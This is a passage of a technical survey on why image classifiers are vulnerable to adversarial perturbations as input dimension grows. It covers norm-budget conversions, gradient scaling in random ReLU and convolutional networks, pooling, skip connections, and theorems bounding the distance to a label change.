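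Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a similar result that covers nonlinear classifiers. If every possible MNIST classifier can be fooled on a given class with probability at least p by perturbations of L2 length ε, then every classifier of the copied images can be fooled with probability at least p by perturbations of L2 length bε, and the converse also holds. The first direction holds because copying a perturbation along with the image makes it b times as long. The converse holds because a classifier of large images can average each block and pass the result to a small-image classifier, and averaging shortens any perturbation by at least a factor of b. An L2 length of bε on b² times as many pixels gives the same root-mean-square change per pixel, so the best achievable robustness per pixel doesn't depend on the number of copies.

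Ordinary training may not reach this optimum, even for a linear model. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) reports an experiment with a single linear layer on all ten MNIST digits, with the images enlarged by copying pixels. At 28 × 28, the model had 92.4% accuracy on clean images and 53.9% under sign perturbations of size 0.1. The next table gives the accuracy under attack for larger images, as a fraction of that 53.9%.

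| Image width | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 84 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| 112 | 0.1 | 1.00 |

Clean accuracy changed by less than 2% throughout. The weight-decay penalty increased with image size, roughly in proportion to d. According to the paper, larger images are longer vectors, so weights of the same L2 norm produce larger scores, and a stronger penalty corrects for this.

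The paper concludes that input dimension and vulnerability have no inherent relationship. It is right that larger inputs need not make a model more vulnerable, as the copying calculation also shows. But the comparison favours the large images, because the 28 × 28 baseline had no weight decay and might have become more robust with some. The experiment shows that stronger regularisation can offset the effect of copied pixels, not that two models trained in the same way will be equally robust. Without weight decay, they clearly were not. Later experiments with deep networks on enlarged images raise the same question.

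### Converting budgets between norms

So far ε has mostly meant a per-pixel budget. To compare it with a budget in another norm, start from a perturbation that moves every value by ε_∞. The Lp norm raises each change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root, which gives (d × ε_∞^p)^(1/p). Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore propose the conversion

ε_p = ε_∞ · d^(1/p)

As the input dimension d grows, an L2 budget must grow like √d, and an L1 budget like d, to allow the same typical change per pixel. A perturbation that changes every pixel by ε_∞ has an MSE of ε_∞² at every image size. In general, the L2 norm of a perturbation is √(d × MSE).

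After this conversion, the shift scales with dimension in the same way for every Lp norm. By the dual-norm formula, an attack with Lp budget ε_p shifts the output by ε_p‖g‖_q, where g is the gradient and 1/p + 1/q = 1. If the entries of g have size m, the shift is ε_∞d^(1/p) × md^(1/q) = ε_∞md. The three cases at the start of this section therefore apply to any of these norms.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also justify the conversion by the signal-to-noise ratio ‖x‖₂/‖δ‖₂, the strength of the image relative to the perturbation. Enlarging a natural image, by raising its resolution or cropping it less, leaves its average squared pixel value about the same. So ‖x‖₂ grows like √d, and an L2 budget must grow like √d to keep the ratio constant. Under an L-infinity budget, the perturbation with the greatest L2 norm changes every pixel value by ε_∞ and has L2 norm ε_∞√d, so a constant ε_∞ also keeps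 the ratio constant. They chose this ratio because it corresponds to a physical power ratio that the eye probably responds to, but they acknowledge that visibility also depends on how finely the perturbation varies across the image.

The signal-to-noise argument fails for L1 budgets, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also state it for them. The strongest L1 attack changes a single value by the whole budget, so its L2 norm equals its L1 norm. For an ImageNet photograph, a per-pixel budget of 1/255 converts to an L1 budget of 590, but no single value can change by 590 because its range is 1. The L1 conversion therefore makes sense only for perturbations spread over most of the image.

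Even for L2, converted budgets are not fully equivalent. An L2 budget of ε_∞√d permits every perturbation that the per-pixel budget permits, plus others that change some pixels more and others less. These extra perturbations let an attacker shift a linear score with Gaussian weights about 25% further, but they give no advantage if all the weights have the same size.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked the conversion by training CIFAR-10 networks against L-infinity attacks and against L2 attacks of various strengths. After they rescaled the strengths by the formula, the curves for accuracy and vulnerability nearly coincided. This supports the conversion between norms at one image size. It does not show whether a constant ε_∞ is equally visible in small and large images, which would need tests on people.

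The table converts a per-pixel budget of 1/255 to L2 and L1 budgets. A per-pixel budget of 8/255 makes both eight times as large. The last column gives the root-mean-square change per value that an L2 budget of 1 allows. The MSE for the 1/255 budget is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ in every row.

| Image | d | L2 budget | L1 budget | Change per value at L2 = 1, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.11 | 3.1 | 9.1 |
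| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.22 | 12 | 4.6 |
| 64 × 64, colour | 12,288 | 0.43 | 48 | 2.3 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 1.52 | 590 | 0.66 |
| 256 × 256, colour | 196,608 | 1.74 | 771 | 0.58 |
| 400 × 400, colour | 480,000 | 2.72 | 1,882 | 0.37 |

### One classifier, different verdicts

If the budget stays fixed without conversion, whether vulnerability grows with d can depend on the type of budget. For a linear score, the shift is proportional to ‖w‖₁ under a fixed per-pixel budget, ‖w‖₂ under a fixed L2 budget, and √d × ‖w‖₂ under a fixed MSE. The next table shows how the shift changes with d in each case.

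| Weights as d grows | Fixed per-pixel budget | Fixed MSE | Fixed L2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant size | Grows like d | Grows like d | Grows like √d |
| Shrink like 1/√d | Grows like √d | Grows like √d | Stays the same |
| Shrink like 1/d | Stays the same | Stays the same | Falls like 1/√d |
| Same few non-zero weights, the rest zero | Stays the same | Grows like √d | Stays the same |

The per-pixel budget and the MSE agree when the weights are spread over the whole image, but not in the last row, where the added pixels don't affect the score. Because the MSE averages over the whole image, an attacker who leaves the added pixels unchanged can change the few pixels that matter by more, up to the end of their range. The L-infinity norm limits each pixel separately, so leaving some pixels unchanged doesn't allow larger changes to the others.

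These changes in the shift still have to be compared with the margin. In Tanay and Griffin's constant-weight case, the margin grows in proportion to d, so the ratio of shift to margin stays constant under a per-pixel budget and falls as 1/√d under a fixed L2 budget. This fits their SVM experiment, where the L2 length needed rose from 4.6 to 31, close to the 33 that √d scaling predicts.

The same disagreement arises with deep networks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained separate networks on food photographs at several sizes and measured the MSE needed to fool each one on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For adversarially trained versions of ResNet50, a standard image network, this MSE fell from 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 × 64 pixels to 0.57 × 10⁻⁴ at 400 × 400. By that measure, the large-image network is more than five times as easy to fool. The root-mean-square change per value,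 which is the square root of the MSE, fell from 4.5 steps of 1/255 to 1.9. But the L2 norm, which is the square root of d times the MSE, rose from 1.97 to 5.22, so the large-image network is harder to fool with a fixed L2 budget.

Fixed MSE and fixed L2 budgets disagree in this way whenever the MSE falls by a smaller factor than d rises. Here d rises by a factor of 39. The two budgets agree for another network in the same study, an adversarially trained MobileNet (a smaller image network) whose task was to identify which image generator had made a picture. Between the same two image sizes, the MSE needed to fool it fell by a factor of about 340 and the L2 norm fell from 0.93 to 0.32, so the larger images were easier to attack by either measure.

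## Why gradients grow with the square root of dimension in untrained networks

Under He initialisation, a neuron with more inputs starts with smaller weights, so the 2014 argument's assumption of constant weights fails in untrained networks. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks Increases with Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved that, with this initialisation, the first-order effect of an attack with a fixed per-pixel budget grows like √d in a wide class of untrained ReLU networks.

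### One neuron with many inputs

Suppose a single output neuron receives all d input values directly, with random weights of mean zero and variance 1/d. As in the earlier calculation, its output stays about the same size as d grows, but an attacker who can change each input value by ε can shift the output by about ε√d.

If the typical weight shrank like 1/d instead of 1/√d, the shift would stay constant as d grows, but the neuron's output on ordinary inputs would weaken. At ImageNet size (d = 150,528), it would be about 388 times weaker. An attacker's changes can shift the output so much because their contributions add up, while the standard 1/√d rule suits inputs whose contributions mostly cancel.

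The one-neuron result doesn't obviously carry over to deep networks, where a pixel influences the output along a huge number of paths. In a convolutional network, each early neuron also receives input from only part of the image.

### The five assumptions

The proof for deep networks needs five assumptions.

| Assumption | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Each ReLU passes half of its inputs, independently of the weights | Usually a very good approximation | Batch normalisation may keep it roughly true |
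| Neurons form layers, and no path visits a layer twice | Depends only on the wiring | Unchanged |
| Every weight has mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to its neuron | True by design under He initialisation | Penalties on the weights may keep it roughly true |
| Weights in different layers are independent | True by design | Fails |
| Weights in the same layer are uncorrelated | True by design | Fails |

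Simon-Gabriel and colleagues called it absurd to expect the weights to stay uncorrelated during training. They treated their theorems as statements about orders of magnitude at initialisation and relied on experiments, covered in a later section, for trained networks. Some theory suggests that the starting weights still matter after training. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022) found that two-layer networks with large random starting weights can inherit a lack of robustness from them when training moves the weights only a little.

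The proof requires the last assumption only for two weights that lead out of the same neuron. Convolution reuses the same weights at every position, which violates the assumption as stated, but the weights leading out of any one neuron are still different weights.

### Counting paths

A path runs from one input value to the output through a single neuron in each layer. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to an input value is a sum over paths. Each path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is on, and zero otherwise. The proof averages the square of this sum over random draws of the weights.

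1. Squaring the sum gives one term for every pair of paths.
2. Two different paths from the same input value must separate somewhere. Where they first separate, they use two different weights leading out of the same neuron. These weights are uncorrelated and have mean zero, so their product averages zero. The other layers are independent, so the whole term averages zero too.
3. That leaves each path paired with itself. At a neuron with n inputs, the squared weight averages 2/n and the ReLU is on half the time, so the step contributes a factor of 2/n × 1/2 = 1/n.
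4. In a fully connected network, the number of paths cancels most of these factors. With hidden layers of 500 and 300 neurons, for example, each path contributes 1/(d × 500 × 300). There are 500 × 300 paths from each input value to the output, so the total is 1/d.

The average squared derivative is therefore 1/d, whatever the network's depth and the width of its hidden layers. A typical derivative has size 1/√d, as in the one-neuron case. The gradient contains d of these derivatives, one per input value, so its average squared L2 norm is 1 and its L1 norm is roughly √d.

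This count includes a ReLU on the output neuron, which real classifiers usually don't have. Without it, the average squared derivative doubles to 2/d but still scales as 1/d.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has two input values, two hidden neurons and one output neuron, with a ReLU on all three neurons and no biases. Each neuron has two inputs, so He initialisation uses a weight variance of 2/2 = 1. Setting each weight to +1 or −1 with equal probability gives this variance. The input is (2, 1).

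Suppose the coin flips give the first hidden neuron the weights (1, −1), the second (1, 1), and the output neuron (1, 1). The hidden neurons compute 2 − 1 = 1 and 2 + 1 = 3, and the output is 4, so every ReLU is on. Two paths lead from the first input value to the output, each with a weight product of 1, so the output's derivative with respect to that value is 2. The two paths from the second input value have products −1 and 1, so the derivative with respect to it is 0. As a check, raising the first input value from 2 to 2.1 changes the output from 4 to 4.2, while raising the second from 1 to 1.1 leaves it at 4.

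The six weights give 64 equally likely networks. Because the first input value is larger than the second, a hidden neuron is on exactly when its first weight is +1. The table sorts the 64 networks by how many hidden neurons are on.

| Hidden neurons on | Networks | Derivative with respect to the first input value | Sum of squared derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 2 in four networks, 0 in the rest | 16 |
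| One | 32 | 1 in sixteen networks, 0 in the rest | 16 |
| Neither | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The average squared derivative is 32/64 = 1/2, which is 1/d. The second input value also gives 1/2, so the average squared L2 norm of the gradient is 1.

The result is exact even though this network violates an assumption. Whether each hidden ReLU is on depends entirely on the sign of one weight.

### How exact is the result?

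Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, showed that the assumption about ReLUs is unnecessary for fully connected networks. Reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights and its constant reverses the sign of its weighted sum. This switches the ReLU between on and off but leaves the squared weights unchanged. If the weights and constants have distributions symmetric around zero, both versions are equally likely, so the factor of 1/2 is exact. The average squared derivative is then exactly 1/d for any fixed input, depth and width.

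*Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) shows that the gradients of a random ReLU network have the same distribution as a product of random weight matrices in which a fair coin flip switches each neuron on or off.

The average squared gradient can still differ greatly from that of a typical network, because a few random initializations with very large gradients can dominate the average. Hanin measured this risk by dividing the average fourth power of a derivative by the square of its average square. This ratio is 3 for a Gaussian variable. In a ReLU network it is at least 2e^(β/2), where β is the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers. With 50 hidden layers of 10 neurons each, β is 5 and the ratio is at least 24, so gradients vary greatly between initializations.

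For a wide network with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and Gaussian weights, Hanin's upper bound on the ratio is only about 19. By Hölder's inequality, the average absolute derivative is then at least 0.23/√d, and it can't exceed 1/√d. The average L1 norm of the gradient is therefore between 0.23√d and √d. The bounds on the ratio don't depend on d, so making the network deep and narrow can change the constant in front of √d, but the norm still grows in proportion to √d.

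### From a class score to the loss

So far the gradient has been that of a single class score, but the attacks described earlier raise the loss. For cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss is

∇L = Σₖ qₖ(∇fₖ − ∇f_c)

where fₖ is the score of class k, qₖ is its probability according to the network, and c is the correct class. The gradients of different class scores are uncorrelated at initialisation, so the average squared entry of ∇L is about ((1 − q_c)² + Σ qₖ²)/d, where the sum runs over the wrong classes.

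An untrained network with ten classes might give each a probability of 0.1. The numerator is then 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, and a typical entry has size 0.95/√d. If the network instead gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest evenly, a typical entry is 90 times smaller. In both cases, the typical size is proportional to 1/√d as long as the probabilities don't change with d.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues inferred that reducing ordinary classification error is also a sensible defense against adversarial examples. This holds if the network becomes more confident because its margin grows relative to the gradients of its scores, and not just because the scores grow.

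### Any layered network

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used a random walk to extend the result beyond fully connected networks. The walk starts at the output and moves backwards. At each neuron it reaches, it follows one of the neuron's n incoming connections, chosen with equal probability. The probability of following a particular path is the product of the factors 1/n along it, which equals the path's contribution to the average squared derivative.

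Every walk ends at some input value, so the probabilities of all the paths add up to 1. The average squared L2 norm of a score's gradient is therefore 1, regardless of the number of inputs, the depth or how the units are connected. In the 2019 abstract, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues called this independence from the network's topology surprising. The proof also doesn't involve the images the network will later classify. If the law also holds for trained networks, it would support the network's design as the answer to the question that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues left open.

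The L1 norm also depends on how the walk's endpoints are spread over the input. If the network is connected to only 100 of the input values, the walk can end only at those 100, and the L1 norm stays at around 10 however many pixels the image has.

A symmetry condition excludes such cases. Each path has a list of the number of inputs to every neuron along it, and the condition requires every input value to have the same collection of lists for its paths to the output. The walk then ends at each input value with probability 1/d, so a typical derivative again has size 1/√d.

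Under this condition, the Lq norm of the gradient scales like d^(1/q − 1/2). The dual-norm formula then gives how an attack's first-order effect scales with d. The next table shows this scaling both with the budget converted to allow the same typical change per value at every d and with the budget unchanged.

| Budget on | Norm of the gradient that counts | Effect with the budget converted | Effect with the budget unchanged |
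|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | L1, grows like √d | Grows like √d | Grows like √d |
| L2 | L2, stays the same | Grows like √d | Stays the same |
| L1 | L-infinity, shrinks like 1/√d | Grows like √d | Shrinks like 1/√d |

The L1 row leaves out a slowly growing logarithmic factor, which arises because the largest of many random entries exceeds the typical one. The L2 row doesn't need the symmetry condition.

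### Convolutional networks

The theorem also covers networks built from convolutional and fully connected layers. This may seem odd, because the derivative of the output with respect to a pixel value must shrink as d grows, while the weights of a convolutional neuron don't. For example, a neuron applied to a 3 × 3 colour patch has 27 inputs and weights of variance 2/27 at every image size.

The shrinking happens where the network combines information from the whole image. Take a single convolutional layer with 64 filters, followed by one output neuron. On a 32 × 32 colour image, the layer has 32 × 32 × 64 = 65,536 neurons, so the output neuron has that many inputs. If the patches wrap around at the borders, each pixel value lies in nine patches and reaches 9 × 64 = 576 of these neurons. Its average squared derivative is

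576 × 1/27 × 1/65,536 = 1/3,072 = 1/d

On a 256 × 256 image, a pixel value still reaches 576 neurons, but the output neuron now has 4,194,304 inputs. The average squared derivative falls to 1/196,608, which is again 1/d. The gradient's L1 norm is roughly √d, so it rises from about 55 to about 443. An attacker can coordinate changes across the whole image even though each convolutional neuron takes input from only a small patch.

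Without wrapping, pixels near the border lie in fewer patches, so the symmetry condition is only approximately true. Mirroring the image at its edges reduces this problem. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also stated that strided layers satisfy the condition exactly when the layer's size is a multiple of the stride, but that isn't generally true. With 3 × 3 patches and a stride of 2, a pixel can lie in one, two or four patches. The mismatch matters little, since for one such layer it lowers the L1 norm by about 3% at every image size.

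Even with an average squared norm of 1, many random convolutional networks could have much smaller gradients. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) addresses this by proving a lower bound on the gradient norm. One step of the proof concerns a weighted average of squared standard Gaussian variables, which has mean 1. This average has at most about a 16% chance of falling below 0.01 and at most about a 1.6% chance of falling below 0.0001.

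### Average pooling

Average pooling is an exception to the √d law. A pooling neuron that averages *a* inputs gives each one a fixed weight of 1/*a*, whereas random weights would typically be about 1/√*a* in size.

At initialisation, average pooling over a 2 × 2 window roughly halves the gradient's length. The gradients of the four neurons in the window each have length about 1 and point in mostly unrelated directions, so their sum has length about 2 and their average about 1/2. A strided convolution also shrinks the image, but it keeps one of the four positions and passes on that neuron's gradient at full length.

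If a network has average-pooling layers with non-overlapping windows of a₁, …, aₙ neurons, the L2 norm of a score's gradient scales like 1/√(a₁ ⋯ aₙ). A typical entry of the gradient scales like 1/√(d × a₁ ⋯ aₙ), where d is the input dimension. The later proof shows that a pooling layer with window size a shrinks the gradient by a factor of √a, whereas an early version of the theorem gave a factor of a.

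Enough pooling removes the L1 norm's dependence on d. Five rounds of 2 × 2 average pooling reduce a 32 × 32 image to a single position and divide the gradient by 32, so its L1 norm falls from about 55 to 1.7. For a 256 × 256 image, eight rounds divide the gradient by 256, and the L1 norm falls from about 443 to 1.7 as well. The L1 norm stops growing with d but doesn't fall to zero, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues overstated the effect when they wrote that such a network should be completely robust to adversarial examples.

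Pooling should also shrink the gradients more than the scores. Neighbouring patches of a photograph tend to look alike, so the same filter gives similar outputs for them, and averaging these outputs hardly weakens the signal.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with six blocks of convolution, batch normalisation and ReLU, each with 64 filters. After every second block, the networks halved the image's height and width by average pooling, striding or max pooling. All ended with a final average pooling and a linear layer. There were 20 networks of each type.

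The networks with average pooling were more robust than those with striding or max pooling. All three types had nearly the same accuracy on clean images, with average pooling slightly ahead of striding and slightly behind max pooling.

However, average pooling left the networks more vulnerable than the theorem implied. Training increased their gradients to about ten times the predicted size, which didn't happen in the strided networks. That increase was about enough to cancel the eightfold reduction that three rounds of 2 × 2 average pooling should produce. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concluded that training violates the theorem's assumptions more severely in networks with average pooling, but they couldn't explain why. The test also used only one image size, so it supports the claim that pooling helps but can't show whether pooling removes the effect of d.

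### Skip connections

The theorem doesn't cover residual networks, which include ResNet50 and many other image classifiers. Their skip connections add a block's input to its output with a fixed weight of 1, which violates the assumption that weights have mean zero and variance 2/n.

With skip connections, the L2 norm of the gradient is no longer independent of architecture. For a simplified calculation, suppose that each block, without its skip connection, preserves the average squared length of the gradient. The skip connection then adds the same amount again. The cross terms average zero because the block's own weights have mean zero, so every block doubles the squared length. After 16 blocks, the number in ResNet50, the gradient would be 256 times as long, unless normalisation or smaller starting weights prevented it. *Mean Field Residual Networks* (2017) similarly found that He initialisation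 is not the best choice for residual networks and that the right scale for the weights depends on depth.

But the number of blocks needn't change with the size of the image. At a fixed depth, the calculation changes only the constant in front of √d. Experiments by De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, fit this. At each input dimension, they attacked 200 random untrained networks with three residual blocks, using ten random images per network. The median L-infinity distance to the nearest adversarial example they found shrank like 1/√d, while the median L2 distance stayed roughly constant.

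### Large gradients and changed labels

A large gradient doesn't by itself make a label easy to change, because rescaling a network's scores changes its gradients but not its labels, as with a linear classifier.

For the same reason, starting with smaller weights is no defence. In a 20-layer ReLU network without bias terms, halving every weight divides both the scores and their gradients by about a million. The labels are exactly as easy to change as before, and the signal becomes too weak for training.

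The √d law avoids this problem at initialisation because He initialisation keeps the typical size of the scores the same at every d. The attacker's first-order shift still grows with d, which suggests that a per-pixel budget of order 1/√d is enough to change a label. But the gradient describes the network only at the starting image, and the score could level off before the label changes. Ruling that out requires theorems about the distance to the decision boundary.

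## How close a random network's inputs are to a change of label

Unless a network with random weights is extremely deep, its score keeps changing as the perturbation grows, until the label changes. Several theorems show that a perturbation with an L2 norm of about ‖x‖/√d is enough to change the label of an image x. If the perturbation is spread evenly over the image, it changes each input value by about 1/√d of the typical size of an input value.

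### The distance that the gradient predicts

Suppose we measure input values in units of their root-mean-square value, so that ‖x‖₂ = √d. The network has one output, whose sign gives the label, and each weight has variance 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to its neuron. (He initialisation uses 2/n, but the extra factor changes no label in a ReLU network without bias terms.)

With no hidden layers, the score w·x is a standard Gaussian variable, and the weight vector has an L2 norm close to 1. The L2 distance to the decision boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖₂, so its median is about 0.67 at every image size. The image's L2 norm is √d, so the distance shrinks relative to that norm as d grows. The table gives the median distances for this classifier when the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5 on the 0–1 scale.

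| Image set | d | L2 distance as a share of ‖x‖₂ | Per-pixel change needed, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 2.4% | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1.2% | 1.9 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.17% | 0.28 |

A step of L2 length 1 in the best direction changes the label for 68% of these random classifiers. Length 2 is enough for 95% and length 3 for 99.7%. Much shorter steps rarely work; length 0.1 is enough for only 8%. For this reason, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* calls ‖x‖/√d essentially the smallest distance possible.

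The gradient predicts the same distances for deep random ReLU networks. Without bias terms, doubling the image doubles the score, so the score f(x) equals g·x, where g is the gradient at x. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, showed that g is equally likely to point in any direction. So whenever g isn't zero, the predicted distance |f(x)|/‖g‖₂ has the same distribution as for the random linear classifier, whatever the depth and width. Depth and width can still change how far the input can move before the prediction becomes inaccurate.

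### How steady the gradient must be

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used a simple lemma to show that a gradient step can change the label in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021). Suppose an attacker takes a step that would change the score by η if the gradient stayed constant. The actual change differs from η by at most |η| times the largest relative change in the gradient within the step's length of the image.

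For example, if the score is 1 and the gradient has length 1, a step of length 2 against the gradient should bring the score to −1. If the gradient vector differs from its starting value by less than 1/2 at every point within that distance, the error in this estimate is less than 1, so the score must end up below zero.

### A proof for two layers

Bubeck and colleagues considered a network with k hidden neurons and the score

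f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ·x)

where ψ is the activation function, each weight vector wᵢ has independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/d, and each aᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The proof has three parts.

The score of a random ReLU network is small, typically about 0.7, whatever d and k are. Each weighted sum wᵢ·x is a standard Gaussian variable. When we square the score and average over the random signs aᵢ, the cross terms between different neurons vanish, so the average squared score is the average of ψ(X)² for a standard Gaussian X, which is 1/2 for a ReLU.

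**The gradient is large by comparison.** The gradient is (1/√k) Σ aᵢ ψ′(wᵢ·x) wᵢ, where ψ′ is the slope of the activation function. Each slope depends only on the part of wᵢ that lies along x, which for Gaussian weights is independent of the part perpendicular to x. Given the slopes, the perpendicular part of the gradient is therefore a Gaussian vector in d − 1 dimensions, whose length varies little when d is large. For a ReLU network, this length is also about 0.7.

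**The gradient changes little along the step.** With a smooth activation function, a perturbation of length R chosen independently of the weights changes each neuron's weighted sum by about R/√d and its slope by a similar amount. The random signs make most of these effects cancel, so the gradient's component in any one direction changes by only about R/d. But an attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the weights, so the proof bounds the change for all perturbations of length up to R and all directions at once. This raises the bound to about R/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Since the attack needs an R of only about 1, the change is small compared with the gradient's length of 0.7.

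A ReLU is harder to handle because its slope jumps from 0 to 1, but few neurons are close enough to the jump for this to matter. On a CIFAR-10-sized input, a perturbation of length 1, fixed in advance, switches about 0.6% of the neurons and changes the gradient by roughly 11% of its length. At ImageNet size, it switches about 0.08% and changes the gradient by roughly 4%. Bubeck and colleagues needed a separate argument for very small distances, where the jumps prevent them from treating the gradient as smooth.

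The resulting theorem shows that a single gradient step of length at most C√log(1/γ), where C is a constant, changes the label with probability at least 1 − γ. For smooth activation functions, the network's width must grow more slowly than exponentially in d. For ReLUs, the width must also be at least a constant times d(log d)². For MNIST images, that is about 35,000 hidden neurons times that constant, far more than most networks have in a layer.

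The proof bounds how much the gradient changes when the input moves in any direction, so it also covers sign perturbations. Sign perturbations with a per-pixel size of order 1/√d stay within the region where the network is nearly linear, so the L2 theorem extends to per-pixel attacks.

Bubeck and colleagues also noted that, in the ReLU case, the attacker could move along Σ aᵢwᵢ, a direction that doesn't depend on the image. About half the neurons are on for any given image, so this direction makes an angle of about 45° with the gradient at that image. The attacker has to move about 1.4 times as far as along the gradient, but can use the same perturbation, or its negative, on nearly every image.

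### More layers and any width

The two-layer theorem extended an earlier result for deeper networks with a restrictive shape. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) assumed a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. Their attack follows the gradient continuously as it changes, so it works even if the gradient turns, provided the gradient does not become too short. Over a distance of order √log d, only about log d of the clearly active neurons in a layer can switch off. Because the next layer is much narrower, the neurons that remain active can still move its values in every direction. The gradient therefore keeps at least a constant length, and the score reaches zero.

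Bartlett and colleagues removed the requirement that layers shrink. Their theorem requires only that the width of the narrowest layer (counting the input) exceed a certain power of the logarithm of the largest width. With probability at least 1 − δ, a step along the gradient of relative length at most c√(log(1/δ)/d) changes the label. The constant c grows exponentially with the number of layers, so for a network of realistic depth the theorem gives the rate at which the distance shrinks but not a useful numerical bound.

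These proofs left open the possibility that exponentially wide networks are robust. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, ruled this out for fully connected networks of fixed depth. They calculated the joint distribution of the score at the image and the score after one gradient step, instead of controlling the gradient in every direction. Their proof therefore needs the network to be nearly linear only along that step, and it allows the widths to grow at any rate. The activation function can be almost any continuous function that isn't constant.

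Montanari and Wu let the step length grow with d, as slowly as one likes, so that the probability of success approaches 1. A fixed length isn't enough because a few random networks give the image an unusually large score. For a wide two-layer ReLU network in high dimension, their formula gives success rates of 68%, 95% and 99.7% for steps of length 1, 2 and 3, the same as for a random linear classifier.

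### Where the gradient misleads

The argument can fail for very deep networks. Bartlett and colleagues proved that if a random ReLU network has at least d³ layers, all sufficiently wide, then with probability at least 0.9 its score is nearly the same for every input of a given length. In that case the score has the same sign everywhere, so no perturbation changes the label.

Each random ReLU layer reduces the angle between different inputs. If two inputs are at right angles, the outputs of the first wide layer are about 71° apart. The angle is 60° after two layers, 53° after three, and about 5° after a hundred. In a deep enough network, the last layer therefore receives almost the same vector for every image.

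The gradient of a deep random network is no smaller relative to its score than in a shallow one. A linear estimate based on the gradient therefore still gives an L2 distance of about 1 to a label change, but this estimate is wrong because the score levels off almost immediately as the input moves.

The exception matters little in practice, because at MNIST size d³ is about 480 million layers. Bartlett and colleagues didn't determine how sensitivity declines between a fixed depth and a depth of d³. Montanari and Wu pointed out that if a deep network gives each label to a substantial share of inputs, most inputs must still be close to a change of label, although a single gradient step would probably not find it.

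### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks reuse their weights across positions, so they contain much less randomness than fully connected ones. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) avoids this problem with a symmetry argument that uses no gradients.

Suppose the input has a vector of c channel values at every position. Rotating all these vectors in the same way doesn't change the distribution of a random first layer's output. A fixed image in a random network therefore behaves like a randomly rotated image in a fixed network. When c is large, nearly every rotation is close to any given sizeable set of rotations. So if the network gives each of two labels to a fair share of the rotated images, almost every rotated image is close to one with the other label.

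If the activation function is odd, meaning ψ(−x) = −ψ(x), each label gets half the rotated images. The later layers can then have any width, depth and weights, as long as they are independent of the first layer. For ReLU networks of fixed depth, Daniely proved that each label gets at least about 1/log c of the rotated images.

This result is of limited use for questions about image size because the distance depends mainly on the number of channels, c. In general it is about ‖x‖/√c. It can be smaller if the positions differ enough, but adding pixels does not reduce it for an image with the same colour everywhere. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so the bound may shrink little as resolution rises. A colour photograph also has only three channels, and the ReLU theorem requires more than log d of them.

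*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* shows that the distance to a change of label shrinks, relative to the input's norm, as the total number of input values d grows. For inputs with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step of constant L2 length changes the label with probability at least 0.95. If most values are not close to zero, that length is of order ‖x‖/√d.

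The proof has the same three parts as the two-layer proof. The hard part is to show that a random convolution cannot stretch any perturbation by more than a constant factor. A convolution acts on each spatial frequency of the image separately, so one large matrix splits into many small ones, and standard results bound each of them.

This theorem also does not cover ordinary image classifiers. It requires smooth activation functions, a fixed depth, and channel counts that fall from layer to layer without dropping below a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. For a 224 × 224 image that logarithm is about 11, so three colour channels are too few unless the constant is small. Ordinary networks also tend to have more channels in deeper layers. The theorem further requires the last layer to have a separate weight for every position, which excludes networks that end by averaging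 over positions.

### Could the boundary be closer still?

The results above are upper bounds on the distance to a label change. De Palma and colleagues proved a lower bound for ReLU networks with infinitely wide hidden layers, including networks with convolutions, skip connections and pooling. With high probability, no label change lies within about ‖x‖/√d of a given image, up to logarithmic factors, in any Lp norm. The result assumes that the resolution just before the first fully connected layer stays a fixed fraction of the input's resolution.

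The rate matches the upper bounds, but the constants are very loose. At ImageNet size, with no loss of resolution inside the network, the formula guarantees an L2 distance of only about 0.0002 with 95% probability. The corresponding figure for a random linear classifier is 0.06. De Palma and colleagues acknowledged that the constant isn't sharp.

They also proved that an image can move much further in a direction fixed in advance before its label changes. With 95% probability, a step of about 3% of ‖x‖₂ doesn't change the label, and this percentage doesn't depend on d. These deep networks therefore tolerate larger steps of random noise than of an adversarial attack, as Fawzi and colleagues found for linear classifiers.

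The table compares the theorems. Distances are L2 norms and omit constants.

| Source | Depth | Width | Activation | Distance to a label change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
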